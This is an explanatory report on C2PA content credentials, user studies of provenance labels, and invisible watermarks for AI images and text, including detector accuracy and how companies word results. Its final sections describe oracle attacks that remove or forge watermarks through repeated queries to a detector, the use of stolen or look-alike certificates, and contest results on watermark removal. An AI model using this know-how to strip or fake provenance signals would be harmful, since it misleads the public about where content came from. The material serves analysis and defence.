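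Anyone can use the public key to check that the private key produced a signature, but the public key cannot create signatures. A public key does not identify its owner, so a certificate authority confirms the signer's identity and puts it in a certificate that not even the owner can alter. C2PA compares this with the web, where an authority confirms that an applicant controls a site's domain name before issuing a certificate for it.

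When a reader opens the photograph in software that supports the standard, the software repeats the calculation and compares the hashes. It then uses the public key to test the signature and looks for the signer on a trust list of recognised signers. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes two successful results. "Valid" means that the picture and its record are intact, and "trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's list. "Trusted" describes only the signer, though readers may take it as a judgement of the photograph.

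The time-stamp shows that the signer's certificate was in force at the time of signing. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, software can then go on checking the signature indefinitely. Without a time-stamp, the record becomes invalid when the certificate expires, even though the photograph has not changed.

At the newspaper, an editor crops the flood picture and brightens it. Editing software that supports the standard writes a second manifest, which lists the edits and includes the camera's manifest. The finished file usually leaves out the original image data, so readers cannot check the camera's hash themselves. They have to rely on the editing software, which checks the hash when the editor adds the original and records the result.

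If the editor crops the picture in software that does not support the standard, the camera's hash no longer matches it. The newspaper can still sign the finished version, which implicitly vouches for the unrecorded crop. If it doesn't sign, a reader's software finds a mismatch, but the hash alone cannot show whether somebody trimmed the edge of the picture or added a body to the water.

C2PA's guidance for app designers distinguishes innocent edits from tampering. After an innocent but unrecorded edit, an app might show the camera's original record with a warning that the history is incomplete. After tampering, it should hide the record or tell readers there is a problem with it. An app that finds only a mismatched hash can't be sure which advice applies.

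### What a successful check proves

If every check succeeds and nobody has stolen the signer's key, the reader knows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the picture or the record since. As with other evidence of origin, the caption could still be false. The assertions in the record could also be false, because a signature proves only that the signer included them.

Some assertions are more trustworthy than others. A camera may record its own GPS position, or the photographer may type in a location afterwards. C2PA's design guidance recommends that apps show the difference, with wording such as "Recorded by the capture device" and "Entered by the creator". The signature protects both entries from later changes, but the typed location is only as reliable as the photographer.

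The signer may also not be the person a reader expects. C2PA's core standard covers the tools that made a file and leaves the identity of people and organisations to optional extensions, so a software company's signature may show which program exported a picture but not who took it. A newspaper can also delete a photographer's name or location from the record for safety, and its software then adds a signed note of the deletion.

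Even a complete and accurate record can accompany a false claim. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) used a genuine photograph of a meteor passing over a volcano. People had shared it with the claim that the meteor fell into the crater, which is how it looks from the photographer's angle. A signature from the camera would have confirmed the photograph but not the claim.

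### Four levels of detail

The full history of a picture can be long and technical, so C2PA's design guidance recommends four levels of display.

| Level | What it shows | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An icon or short notice that Content Credentials are present | Everyone who sees the item |
| 2 | A summary, including the signer, the time of signing and how the item began | Ordinary readers |
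| 3 | The full history, including edits and source files | Readers who want to look further |
| 4 | All the technical data, usually in a separate tool | Journalists, forensic experts and lawyers |

Level 1 may also include a statement about AI, because some laws require one. The guidance criticises the phrase "Made with AI" because it does not distinguish a picture generated entirely by AI from one with a small AI edit. It also warns designers about the implied truth effect.

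Readers may not be able to tell from a list of edits whether an edit matters. Feng and colleagues describe a photograph of France's football team at the presidential palace after the 2018 World Cup. A cropped version appeared to show Black players in the second row, which led to accusations of discrimination, but the original showed Black players in the front row too. Readers would not have learned this from the word "cropped", so an app would need to show them the missing part.

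The scheme relies on readers opening the summary when they have a reason to. Readers who see only the icon learn that a record exists but not what it contains. The record might identify the whole picture as AI-generated, so the Content Credentials icon does not mean the picture is a genuine photograph.

### Incomplete and invalid records

Feng and colleagues ran the first study of how showing signed metadata affects belief. They showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock Twitter feed with nine posts, most of them from the archives of the fact-checking site Snopes. Participants rated how far they trusted each picture or video and how far they agreed with a claim about it, both on five-point scales. They then rated the same posts with an added icon that opened a record of the item's origin and edits.

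The records helped people recognise deceptive composites, which are pictures made from two or more others. Trust in the composites fell by 0.65 to 0.75 points, depending on the subject, and agreement with the false claims fell by 0.82 to 0.92.

About half of the participants saw only intact records. The others saw a feed with two records marked "incomplete", meaning someone had edited the item without updating its record, and two marked "invalid", meaning someone had tampered with the record. Feng and colleagues deliberately left these words unexplained, as a platform might. The table gives the results for honest posts, whose claims matched the picture.

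| Record on an honest post | Change in trust | Change in agreement with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, in a feed where all records were intact | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Intact, in a feed with some faulty records | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 |

An intact record did little to raise trust in an honest post unless participants could compare it with faulty records, while a faulty record lowered trust considerably. Rating the same posts twice could by itself have changed participants' answers, but comparing the two groups gives similar results. Trust in one honest news article fell 0.48 points more with an incomplete record than with an intact one, and trust in another fell 1.13 points more with an invalid record than with an intact one. These figures depend heavily on a few posts.

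Tampering gave participants a fair reason to lose trust, even though this article was honest. A gap in the history is a much weaker reason, since ordinary editing software can cause it. Of the two posts with incomplete records, one was honest and the other deceptive, so the warning did not help participants tell them apart.

Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the reliability of the record with the reliability of the picture. Participants' comments support this. One suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with something like "unreliable source", and several wanted green for trustworthy pictures and red for untrustworthy ones. Another thought the name Adobe in a record meant somebody had manipulated the image. Yet participants rated their understanding of the display 4.11 out of 5 on average. The researchers tried three icon designs and four names for the feature and found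 no clear difference in these ratings.

C2PA funded the study, and its authors included BBC and Adobe employees, but the results are not favorable to the standard. They suggest that attaching a record could leave an honest photographer worse off if someone later edits the picture with software that doesn't support the standard and an app then displays a warning. That risk is greatest while few tools support the standard.

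### Detailed records and trust in news outlets

A much larger experiment found that records can increase trust. In late 2024, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues tested 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. They presented the results in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* at a 2026 conference on social media research.

Each participant saw six article previews designed for a phone, three from one of their country's more trusted outlets and three from a less trusted one. The British outlets were BBC News and The Sun. Under the pictures, participants saw either nothing or one of three displays. The smallest was little more than a Content Credentials logo. The second added source details, such as the photographer, date and place. The third, a full panel, also described how the outlet had verified the picture and how it had been edited.

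Participants then rated the outlet and its pictures on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher the ratings were than with no display.

| Display | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its pictures | Clarity about the pictures' origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source details | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full panel | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

The full panel raised source trust by about 8% of the scale's range, which is substantial for a few lines of text under a picture. The logo had a much smaller effect, and in the United States it did not raise trust.

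Each step up in detail raised trust in less trusted outlets by about 0.05 points more than in more trusted ones, or 0.16 points over all three steps. The two kinds of outlet started about one point apart, so the full panel closed around a sixth of the gap. Trattner and colleagues suggest this was because less trusted outlets had more room to improve.

The results seem to conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding that intact records had almost no effect on how participants judged honest posts. One likely reason is that participants in the earlier study had to click an icon to see the record, while Trattner and colleagues displayed it already open. Also, most posts in the earlier study's mock Twitter feed came from invented accounts, while the news previews carried the names of real outlets, and readers may have had more reason to believe those outlets about where a picture came from.

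Trattner and colleagues also argue that the panels raised trust in the outlet by making its pictures seem more credible. Their statistics fit this explanation, because the panels no longer predicted trust in the outlet once the researchers controlled for the pictures' credibility. But participants gave both ratings in the same part of the survey, and people may rate an outlet's pictures as credible because they already trust the outlet. The experiment is better evidence that the panels raised trust than of how they did so.

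### Whether the extra trust is deserved

Higher ratings may be enough for a publisher, but readers benefit only if the panels direct their trust to outlets and pictures that deserve it. Trattner and colleagues could measure an increase in trust but not an improvement in discernment, because nothing in their experiment deserved distrust. They used genuine articles with stock or editorial photographs and deliberately excluded AI-generated images.

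The researchers invented details about a picture when the real ones were unavailable, and they used the same placeholder text for all edits because they could seldom verify the actual ones. Participants could not tell, and their trust still rose. A dishonest publisher might gain as much trust from an equally detailed panel with invented contents.

The experiment also did not test the effect of a signature, because participants read text in a picture of an article and could not check anything. An ordinary caption with the same photographer, date and place might have worked as well, but no group saw one. The full panel also described the outlet's verification work, so readers may have been responding to a promise that journalists had checked the picture, which C2PA metadata cannot prove.

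The survey also drew attention to the panels. Before rating the outlet, participants answered questions about whether they could tell who had made each picture, when, and whether anybody had verified or edited it. People with a panel would have gone back to read it, and people without one may have noticed what was missing. Trattner and colleagues acknowledge that displaying the panels so prominently probably increased their effect. On a real news site, most readers would scroll past a small icon without opening it.

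The study is therefore good evidence that prominent details about a picture's origin raise trust in the outlet that shows them. To find out whether people trust the outlets and pictures that deserve it, researchers could give equally detailed panels to reliable and unreliable publishers, and include some records that reveal a misleading edit. Feng and colleagues' test of deceptive composites comes closest to this. Its results are an encouraging sign that people will lower their trust when they read a record that contains clear evidence against a picture.

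### Trust that spreads from picture to article

A smaller experiment from 2025 suggests that readers may treat a record about a picture as if it also covered the article around it. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues asked 202 people in Britain and the United States to choose articles on a mock news site. Some saw a C2PA label under the pictures, and others saw a new "Image Trust Score", which always gave the top grade, A. About a quarter of the participants saw no label.

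The labels described only the picture, but none significantly raised trust in it, while all of them raised trust in the article. 44% of participants included the trustworthiness of the article when asked what the label meant. Only 2% to 6%, depending on the label, clicked for an explanation.

The study measured trust in the article in an unusual way, by asking participants whether they trusted the article they had just chosen more than the three others on offer. With about 50 people in each group, it could also have missed a modest effect on trust in the pictures. The misreading is harder to dismiss, and it resembles the confusion in Feng and colleagues' experiment, except that here it favoured the publisher.

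### The BBC's trials

In 2024, the BBC announced that Content Credentials would appear on its news site and app, at first only on some material from BBC Verify, its fact-checking team (BBC, *New technology to show why images and video are genuine*). Readers could press a button under pictures and videos to see "how we verified this", according to a post by BBC Research & Development. One of the first stories to use it was about armed gangs storming a prison in Haiti (BBC News Labs, *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust*).

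Trattner and colleagues cite a BBC study in which the credentials increased trust among 83% of participants, and 96% found them useful. The 83% figure does not show how much those participants' trust rose. Trattner and colleagues add that the BBC tested only its own brand and did not measure the transparency and accountability that it thought had produced the gain.

The button's wording also matters because it introduced an account of journalists' checks, which can include evidence about the event itself. If readers trusted the BBC more after learning how its staff had confirmed a video's location, they were responding to the reporting as well as to the file's history. That may be a sensible reason to trust a story, but a platform that shows only a signature should not expect the same result.

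The BBC has also studied how much detail to show. Its *Does provenance build trust?* explains that some people have little interest in the details or do not know how news production works, while others want to examine the evidence themselves. A full record would overwhelm the first group. Trattner and colleagues report that early BBC research suggested simpler labels sometimes work better, but in their own experiment the fullest panel did best. The BBC also found larger gains among people who did not normally use its news, while Trattner and colleagues found that the panels improved regular users' views of an outlet's pictures slightly more than other people's.

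### False confidence and the case for inspectable records

In an opinion piece for TIME, *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) argues that watermarks and detectors may leave people worse off by creating false confidence in content marked as genuine. The objection applies at least as well to signed metadata, because news organisations use it to vouch for their pictures. A reader who sees the icon may assume that somebody has checked the whole story, and stop looking for a false caption or a staged scene.

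The experiments make it plausible that credentials could lead people to believe falsehoods. In Forstner and colleagues' study, many participants took a label on a picture as a rating of the article. In Trattner and colleagues' study, a logo that gave participants almost no information slightly increased their trust. But neither study paired a signed photograph with a false claim, so neither shows that credentials have this effect.

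Supporters can argue that signed metadata, unlike a simple badge, gives readers a record to inspect. C2PA's explainer says this record can be useful even when the signer is unknown or malicious. A reader who finds no useful information about the signer has a reason to be cautious. A signature also makes it harder for a publisher to disown a picture that turns out to be misleading.

Showing who signed a file works well against impersonation. If a video carries the BBC's logo but another organisation's signature, anyone who opens the record can see the mismatch. It helps less with false captions, and it relies on readers opening the record, which few of Forstner and colleagues' participants did. Journalists and fact-checkers may check the record for the public, but some people will see their findings only after they have seen and believed the post.

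The disagreement is therefore partly about design. An icon alone encourages the false confidence that Ziv describes, while a display that names the signer shows readers whose claims they are trusting without requiring a click.

### Adoption in late 2026

Support for the standard is growing from a small base. In June 2025, C2PA began certifying products that create or check Content Credentials correctly and meet its security requirements. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. The count of certified products understates how many use the standard, because companies can adopt it without certification. It also combines different kinds of product, so it does not show how many cameras or phones sign photographs.

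Some devices already sign images when they capture them. Leica introduced a stills camera with Content Credentials in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach them to pictures from the built-in camera app. Signing video has taken longer. The BBC's *Content Credentials* (September 2025) described a new video camera as one of the first to sign footage as it records. To demonstrate the standard, the BBC used AI to put new backgrounds behind real footage of its correspondent Marc Cieslak, and showed how the credentials could reveal the changes.

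Phones matter most for eyewitness pictures, since few people carry a professional camera when something unexpected happens. But older phones will remain in use for years, and a signature made at capture helps the public only if it survives until publication. Often it doesn't, because platforms drop metadata. C2PA's deployment guidance advises people to be cautious about content with missing credentials, which for now would include most genuine pictures.

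Public bodies are beginning to sign their material too. C2PA cites the US Defense Department, whose media library, the Defense Visual Information Distribution Service, lets visitors click on an image to see its history. The British government announced a trial on 6 October 2026. According to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, it would attach credentials to some of its digital content over the following weeks, showing who created each item, where, with what tools, and how it was edited. No results seem to have appeared yet.

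People can check an item's signed metadata with a free tool such as Adobe's Inspect. They have to leave the page where they saw the item, so journalists and fact-checkers will probably use the tool more than the general public.

The announcement promises that people can verify that content comes from the government and "has not been changed in a misleading way". Verifying the source is realistic if the government signs the file and protects its key. The promise about misleading changes goes too far, because software can detect a change and list the recorded edits, but a person has to judge whether they are misleading.

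The trial could be most useful against fake announcements, such as a deepfake of a minister. A government signature would confirm that a video is genuine, but a missing signature would prove little while the government signs only some of its content.

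## Invisible watermarks and what a detector's answer is worth

An invisible watermark, unlike signed metadata, is part of the picture, sound or text itself. How far people should trust a detector's result depends on how often the detector is wrong and how much AI content carries the watermark.

### How an image watermark works

An image watermark needs an encoder, which adds the pattern, and a decoder, which looks for it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google trained the pair behind its own watermark. The training repeats four steps over many pictures:

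1. The encoder slightly changes a picture's pixels.
2. The training software alters the picture at random, for example by cropping it, compressing it or adding a filter.
3. The decoder tries to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones.
4. The training software adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce mistakes, within a limit on how different the marked picture may look from the original.

The decoder gives each picture a score, and engineers choose a threshold above which they count the watermark as found. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more watermarks. Gowal and colleagues first decide how many false alarms to accept, then set the threshold to match. They tested a version of SynthID intended for outside companies at a threshold that allowed one false alarm per 1,000 unmarked pictures.

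A stronger watermark pattern survives more changes and can hold more information, but it is easier to see. To test whether the watermark was invisible, Google's team compared marked and unmarked copies side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They wanted to be right only about half the time, the same as if they were guessing. Pictures with few colours or little detail, such as logos, are the hardest to mark invisibly, so a detector can miss the watermark in a simple picture that nobody has altered. Google lists too little detail as a common reason for an unclear result.

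Google adds the watermark after the generator has finished the picture, so the same encoder works with any generator. The watermark can also carry a short message, called a payload, which lets one detector identify which of several generators made the picture.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark in text has to be in the choice of words, since there are no pixels to adjust. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and several tokens would often work equally well. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe a simple scheme that uses this freedom. Before the model picks each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the model's scores for the green tokens, so the model picks them more often. The lists keep changing, so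 readers see no pattern, but anyone with the key can rebuild them and count the green tokens.

Suppose that half of all words count as green by chance. An unmarked passage of 200 words should then contain about 100 green ones. If a passage contains 130, the detector measures how unusual that is:

**z = (130 − 100) ÷ √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 ÷ √50 ≈ 4.2**

The square root is the standard deviation of the count, about 7 words, so this passage is 4.2 standard deviations above the average. If the counts follow a bell curve, only about one unmarked passage in 90,000 would score that high. This false-alarm rate is different from the probability that a human wrote the passage, which also depends on how common marked text is.

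Short passages give much weaker evidence. A 40-word passage with 26 green words has the same 65% share, but its z is only 1.9, and about one in 35 unmarked passages would score at least as high.

The green list makes the model favour some words over others, which can slightly lower the quality of its writing. SynthID-Text, Google's watermark for text, can avoid this by choosing each word through a small tournament. The model draws several candidate words according to its usual probabilities. The key and the preceding words determine a random-looking number for each candidate, and the candidate with the higher number wins each round. To check a passage, the detector recalculates the numbers for its words and averages them. Marked text has a higher average because words with high numbers tended to win.

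Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". If a model gives "overcast" a 60% chance and "grey" a 40% chance, and draws two candidates, both are "overcast" 36% of the time and they differ 48% of the time. When they differ, each word has the higher number half the time on average, and the word with the higher number wins. "Overcast" therefore wins 36% + 24% = 60% of the time, the same as without a watermark.

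If the model assigns one word a 99% probability, two words drawn from its predictions will differ only about 2% of the time, so the key can rarely affect which word is chosen. This is why text watermarks are weak in computer code and in factual statements that have only one right wording.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely available models. With the threshold set at one false alarm per 100 unmarked passages, the detector caught 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On code, it did little better than chance, scoring a marked program higher than an unmarked one only 55% to 57% of the time. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart.

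Companies may detect watermarks better when they use their own detectors on their own models' output. According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), the company's detector caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at the same target for false alarms, but far fewer after editing.

Unlike watermark detectors, tools such as Pangram and GPTZero look for phrasing typical of AI. They can examine text from any model, but a change of style can cause errors. When the research group Epoch AI had language models imitate particular authors, up to one in five AI texts escaped detection, according to The Decoder.

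### What each result is worth

In an invented example, 40% of the images that people check are synthetic. One company's generator made a fifth of the synthetic images and watermarked all of them. The company's detector finds 95% of these watermarks and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 unmarked images. For 10,000 images, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | Watermark found | Watermark not found |
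|---|---|---|
| 800 synthetic images from the company's generator | 760 | 40 |
| 3,200 synthetic images from other generators | 3 | 3,197 |
| 6,000 real images | 6 | 5,994 |

The detector finds a watermark in 769 images, and 763 of them (99%) are synthetic, so a positive result is nearly conclusive. Of the 9,231 images without a detected watermark, 3,237 are synthetic, so a negative result lowers the estimated probability that an image is synthetic only from 40% to about 35%. A positive result multiplies the odds that an image is synthetic by about 190, and a negative result multiplies them by about 0.8.

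A negative result is strong evidence that the company's generator didn't make a picture. The generator made 8% of all the images but only 40 of the 9,231 negatives, or 0.4%. But a negative result is only weak evidence that the picture is real, which is what people will usually want to know.

A negative result is more informative when the detector covers more generators. If the generators it covered made four-fifths of synthetic images, and its accuracy stayed the same, a negative result would lower the estimated probability that an image is synthetic from 40% to about 14%. The improvement would be smaller for deceptive images, because people who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no watermark.

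False alarms matter more when marked items are rare. Suppose a platform scans a million items, of which only 1,000 carry the watermark. If the detector finds 950 of those but wrongly flags one in 1,000 unmarked items, it raises 999 false alarms, so about half of its positives are false. A fact-checker testing a suspicious picture usually starts with higher odds that it is marked. Automatic scanning lacks that advantage, and Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to eventually check most of the content shared on the web. If the false-alarm rate were one in 100,000 and the detector still found 95% of the watermarks, only about 10 of its 960 positives would be false.

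Text detectors are far from that standard. With OpenAI's figures of 80% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate, the same scan would find 800 marked passages and wrongly flag 9,990 others, so only about 7% of the flagged passages would actually be marked.

A detector with a low average error rate might still often be wrong about one kind of photograph, and disputed cases, such as the five politicians' pictures that Full Fact investigated, may not be typical.

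Even a correct positive can mislead people about how much AI contributed. Google's detector reports a watermark when Google's AI made or edited "all or part" of an image, so a real photograph with one AI edit can test positive. A detector for Claude's watermark likewise cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) warns that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own writing could end up with a marked press release. Anthropic expects light proofreading to leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word.

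### How companies word the result

An invisible watermark affects what people believe only through the message that software shows them. Companies word that message differently even when they use the same technology.

Google's help page for Gemini says that if the software does not detect SynthID, Google's AI did not make or edit the picture, although another company's AI might have. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for software developers, says the same result means only that no evidence was found, and that OpenAI's tools might still have made the file.

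OpenAI's wording is more accurate. In the invented example, Google's stronger wording would be right more than 99% of the time, but that assumes an ordinary mix of images. It is most likely to be wrong about copies that people have cropped, filtered or photographed from a screen, and pictures that cause public arguments often circulate in that form. Some versions of the Maduro picture, which Google's AI had made, contained no detectable watermark. The same help page says that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations, but a user who sees only Gemini's answer may never read that.

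A negative result can also depend on which of Google's tools someone uses. According to the help page, Gemini recognises only content from Google's own AI, while Google's SynthID site also recognises content from several other companies' AI. Someone could upload an OpenAI image to Gemini, learn that Google's AI did not make it, and wrongly conclude that it isn't AI-generated.

Gemini adds another complication because it is a chatbot, and it answers questions about a video by combining the watermark scan with "its own reasoning", as Google puts it. The scan and the chatbot's opinion of how a video looks have very different error rates, so users need to know which one they are reading. Gemini can also identify which seconds of the sound or picture contain the watermark, which helps when somebody has inserted a synthetic clip into real footage.

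A detector can give answers other than yes or no. Google's public detector for text uses two thresholds and reports scores between them as uncertain. Young and colleagues recommend a stricter approach, in which the public sees only high-confidence results and forensic investigators can also see weaker ones. This would prevent some false accusations, but people might take the absence of a high-confidence result as proof that a picture is real.

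No experiment seems to have tested how people respond to different results from a watermark detector. The closest studies test labels. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, 81 people saw prepared displays such as "5/5 Claims Verified", which concern the accuracy of a text. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), people judged speech clips, about half of which came with a note saying the clip was from "a verified source". No participant in either study was told that software had checked for a watermark and found none.

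Feng and colleagues found that people trusted honest posts less when an unexplained notice called the posts' records "incomplete", and several studies found that people treat a missing AI label as mild reassurance. People may well find "no watermark found" just as reassuring, or more so, since software has apparently checked the picture. Researchers could test this by showing people the same image with either "No Google watermark found" or "Not made by Google AI" and asking whether they think it is a photograph. A third group could also be told how many generators the detector covers.

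### Who can check what in late 2026

Google first let journalists and other selected testers use its SynthID Detector site in 2025. In May 2026, according to ARY News' *Google SynthID AI watermarking expands to Chrome and Search*, Google had decided against a public site and was building detection into its other products instead. In October, however, the site that Kohli announced opened to everyone. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that it recognises watermarked content from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow.

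Other companies run their own detectors, some of which EBU (2026) surveyed after a summer of launches. Many also check for signed metadata.

| Detector | What people can check | Whose AI it covers | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Images, video, sound | Google and partners | Anyone |
| OpenAI's public checker | Images, sound, PDFs | OpenAI | Anyone |
| Meta's detector | Images, video, sound | Meta | Anyone |
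| TikTok's detector | Images, video | TikTok and its sister apps | Anyone |
| OpenAI's text check | Text | OpenAI | Approved organisations |
| Anthropic's text check | Text | Anthropic | Eligible organisations |

Someone who doesn't know which tool made a suspicious picture may therefore need to try several sites. Meta, for example, uses its own watermark, Content Seal, instead of SynthID.

The detectors that exist do not always work. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS published a study of thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and the voice generator ElevenLabs. They found no dedicated public detector for seven of them, though new rules in California and the European Union had just taken effect. They ran 243 tests, and only one of the six available detectors correctly identified every image from its own company's generator.

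That result is a reason for caution when a detector reports no watermark, but it doesn't rank the detectors, because a detector failed whether it missed one image or most of them. It also doesn't measure false alarms, since a detector could recognise all of its company's images by reporting a watermark in everything. The test took place before Google opened its site to the public, so a repeat might find better coverage.

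The public still has no equivalent tool for text. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its new Claude models would watermark everything they write, using a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models with text watermarks, including several that predate the announcement. On six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit watermarking to Europe.

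Many users reacted angrily. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* reports a fear that others would see a watermark in a person's writing and assume AI had done all the work. That fear is reasonable, because a positive result reveals little about what the person did and what the AI did.

Fears that watermarking lowers the quality of a model's output have less support. Nemecek and colleagues found that SynthID-Text affected prose no more than rerunning the model with different random numbers did. Of the two models tested on code, one had a pass rate 3.1 percentage points lower with the watermark, and the other showed no measurable loss. They had to use freely available models because Anthropic has not released matching samples of Claude's writing with and without the watermark.

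Some users also suspected that the watermark would identify them. Anthropic denies this, but outsiders cannot confirm the denial. As Nemecek and colleagues explain, a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text to a customer by finding which key matches, without adding anything to the words. Only an audit of how the company manages its keys could rule that out.

Anthropic offers its text detector to groups such as regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, and to some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI is offering its detector to researchers first. In October 2026, it planned to start marking ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

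Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and former OpenAI researcher, proposed this family of text watermarks in 2022. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson was "disappointed" by the lack of effective detection tools for the public.

### Should everyone be able to run a detector?

Companies have a security reason to restrict who can use their detectors. Someone who wants to remove a watermark can alter a picture slightly, submit it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Someone who wants to fake a watermark can alter a real photograph in the same way until the detector reports one. Security researchers call this an oracle attack, because the attacker uses the detector's answers to learn whether each change worked. Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks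 or separate keys, before they open a detector to the public.

Limits on use also help, though they slow down a casual forger more than an organised one. Gemini allows about ten image checks in 24 hours, and OpenAI sets strict limits for software that submits files automatically. An attacker who needed 1,000 attempts would take about 100 days with one Gemini account, but only about a day with 100 accounts.

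Restricting access to a detector does little to stop people who avoid watermarks by using an unmarked generator. It also makes the public wait for selected organisations to test a picture, which may have spread widely by then. Public access with limits on use seems better for images and sound, where false alarms can be rare and speed matters. Google's decision in October suggests that it now agrees.

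How much detail a detector should reveal is harder to settle. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to release detectors that show a score as well as a verdict, so that outsiders can measure error rates. But scores would help attackers, who could see whether each change moved the score closer to the threshold. Giving scores only to accredited auditors, which Nemecek and colleagues also suggest, would meet most of the need with less risk.

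Some watermarks use a public key, which lets anyone check for the mark without being able to forge it. The company would then no longer control who can run a detector. This would not prevent removal, because an attacker could test edits against the detector on their own computer as often as necessary.

The case for restricting text detectors is stronger for now, because a false alarm can become an accusation against a particular person. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a university that checked 5,000 honestly written essays would flag about 50. Yet Anthropic's rules let educational organisations apply for access and do not offer this to individual students. A student wrongly accused because of a detector's result would have no obvious way to repeat the test, and would depend on the university or Anthropic to find the mistake.

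## Stripping, forgery and false doubt

Someone who wants to mislead people about a picture's origin can strip a provenance signal from it or forge one. Stripping leaves more pictures without a signal they should have, so it mainly reduces what readers can infer when the signal is missing. Forgery mainly makes the signal less reliable when it is present, because some pictures that carry it should not.

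The hypothetical label used earlier appears on 30% of synthetic images and 1% of real ones. If forgers add it to more real images, so that 10% of them have it, the likelihood ratio falls from 30 to 3. A reader who initially thinks an image has a 40% chance of being synthetic should then raise that to 67% on seeing the label, instead of 95%. Among 1,000 such images, 120 synthetic ones still have the label, but so do 60 real ones instead of 6. The forgeries only slightly raise the chance that an unlabelled image is synthetic, from 32% to 34%.

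Stripping does the most damage when most synthetic images are labelled, because readers then have good reason to take a missing label as a sign that an image is real. If 90% of synthetic images carry a label, an unlabelled image has only a 6% chance of being synthetic. If people strip enough labels to cut that share to 60%, the chance rises to 21%, while a labelled image is still about 98% likely to be synthetic.

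Forgers want to put a credential on fakes if it is meant to show that a camera took the picture. While such a credential is rare, a few forgeries can devalue it. Suppose 2% of the 600 real images have one, and forgers add one to 1% of the 400 synthetic images. Then 12 real images and 4 synthetic ones have a camera credential, so a quarter of the pictures with one are fakes.

These averages probably understate the harm. Nobody has much reason to forge a signal on a holiday photograph, so forgeries would be most common on pictures people argue about.

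### How easily people remove and fake each signal

Young and colleagues, in their Microsoft study, list the known attacks on each kind of signal. Their assessment comes to roughly this:

| Signal | Removing it | Faking it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Easy for a novice | Easy for a novice |
| Signed metadata | Easy for anyone | Hard to fake a particular signer's signature, but easy to paste the Content Credentials icon onto a picture |
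| Invisible watermark | Possible for a skilled attacker | Difficult but possible, especially for someone who knows how the watermark works |

Visible labels offer the least protection. Young and colleagues cite an October 2025 report that the web was full of tools for removing the visible mark from videos made with OpenAI's Sora 2. A mark across most of the picture would be harder to remove cleanly, but few people would want to use a picture marked that way.

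Signed metadata is easy to lose but hard to forge, so a missing record is much weaker evidence than a valid one. The main risk with a valid record is that the signer is not who the reader thinks. A forger may use a stolen certificate or one issued under a name similar to a real organisation's, and C2PA has to keep such certificates off its trust list.

An invisible watermark is harder to remove than metadata, but no signature protects it. If a forger manages to transfer a watermark from one picture to another, the detector reads a genuine reference number that belongs to the first picture.

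### Removing invisible watermarks

Researchers have repeatedly shown that experts can remove watermarks without spoiling the picture. In 2024, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, held a contest called "Erasing the Invisible", in which entrants tried to remove invisible watermarks while preserving image quality. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes the entry that won both tracks, including one in which entrants did not know which watermarks they faced. The winning entry worked against fundamentally different kinds of watermark.

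*Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that even the team in fifth place, out of 65 participants, removed the watermarks from all 150 test images with little loss of quality. StegaStamp is a published method from 2020, so this result doesn't show how well a company's current watermark would have resisted removal. The contest also measured only removal, not how easily the same people could have forged a watermark.

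Young and colleagues cite 2025 work by Fu, Carter and colleagues, who found that editing a picture with an AI image generator can destroy watermarks designed to survive ordinary distortions. Someone who only wants to improve a picture may therefore remove its watermark without knowing it had one. O'Reilly, Jin and colleagues found similar weaknesses in watermarks for speech.

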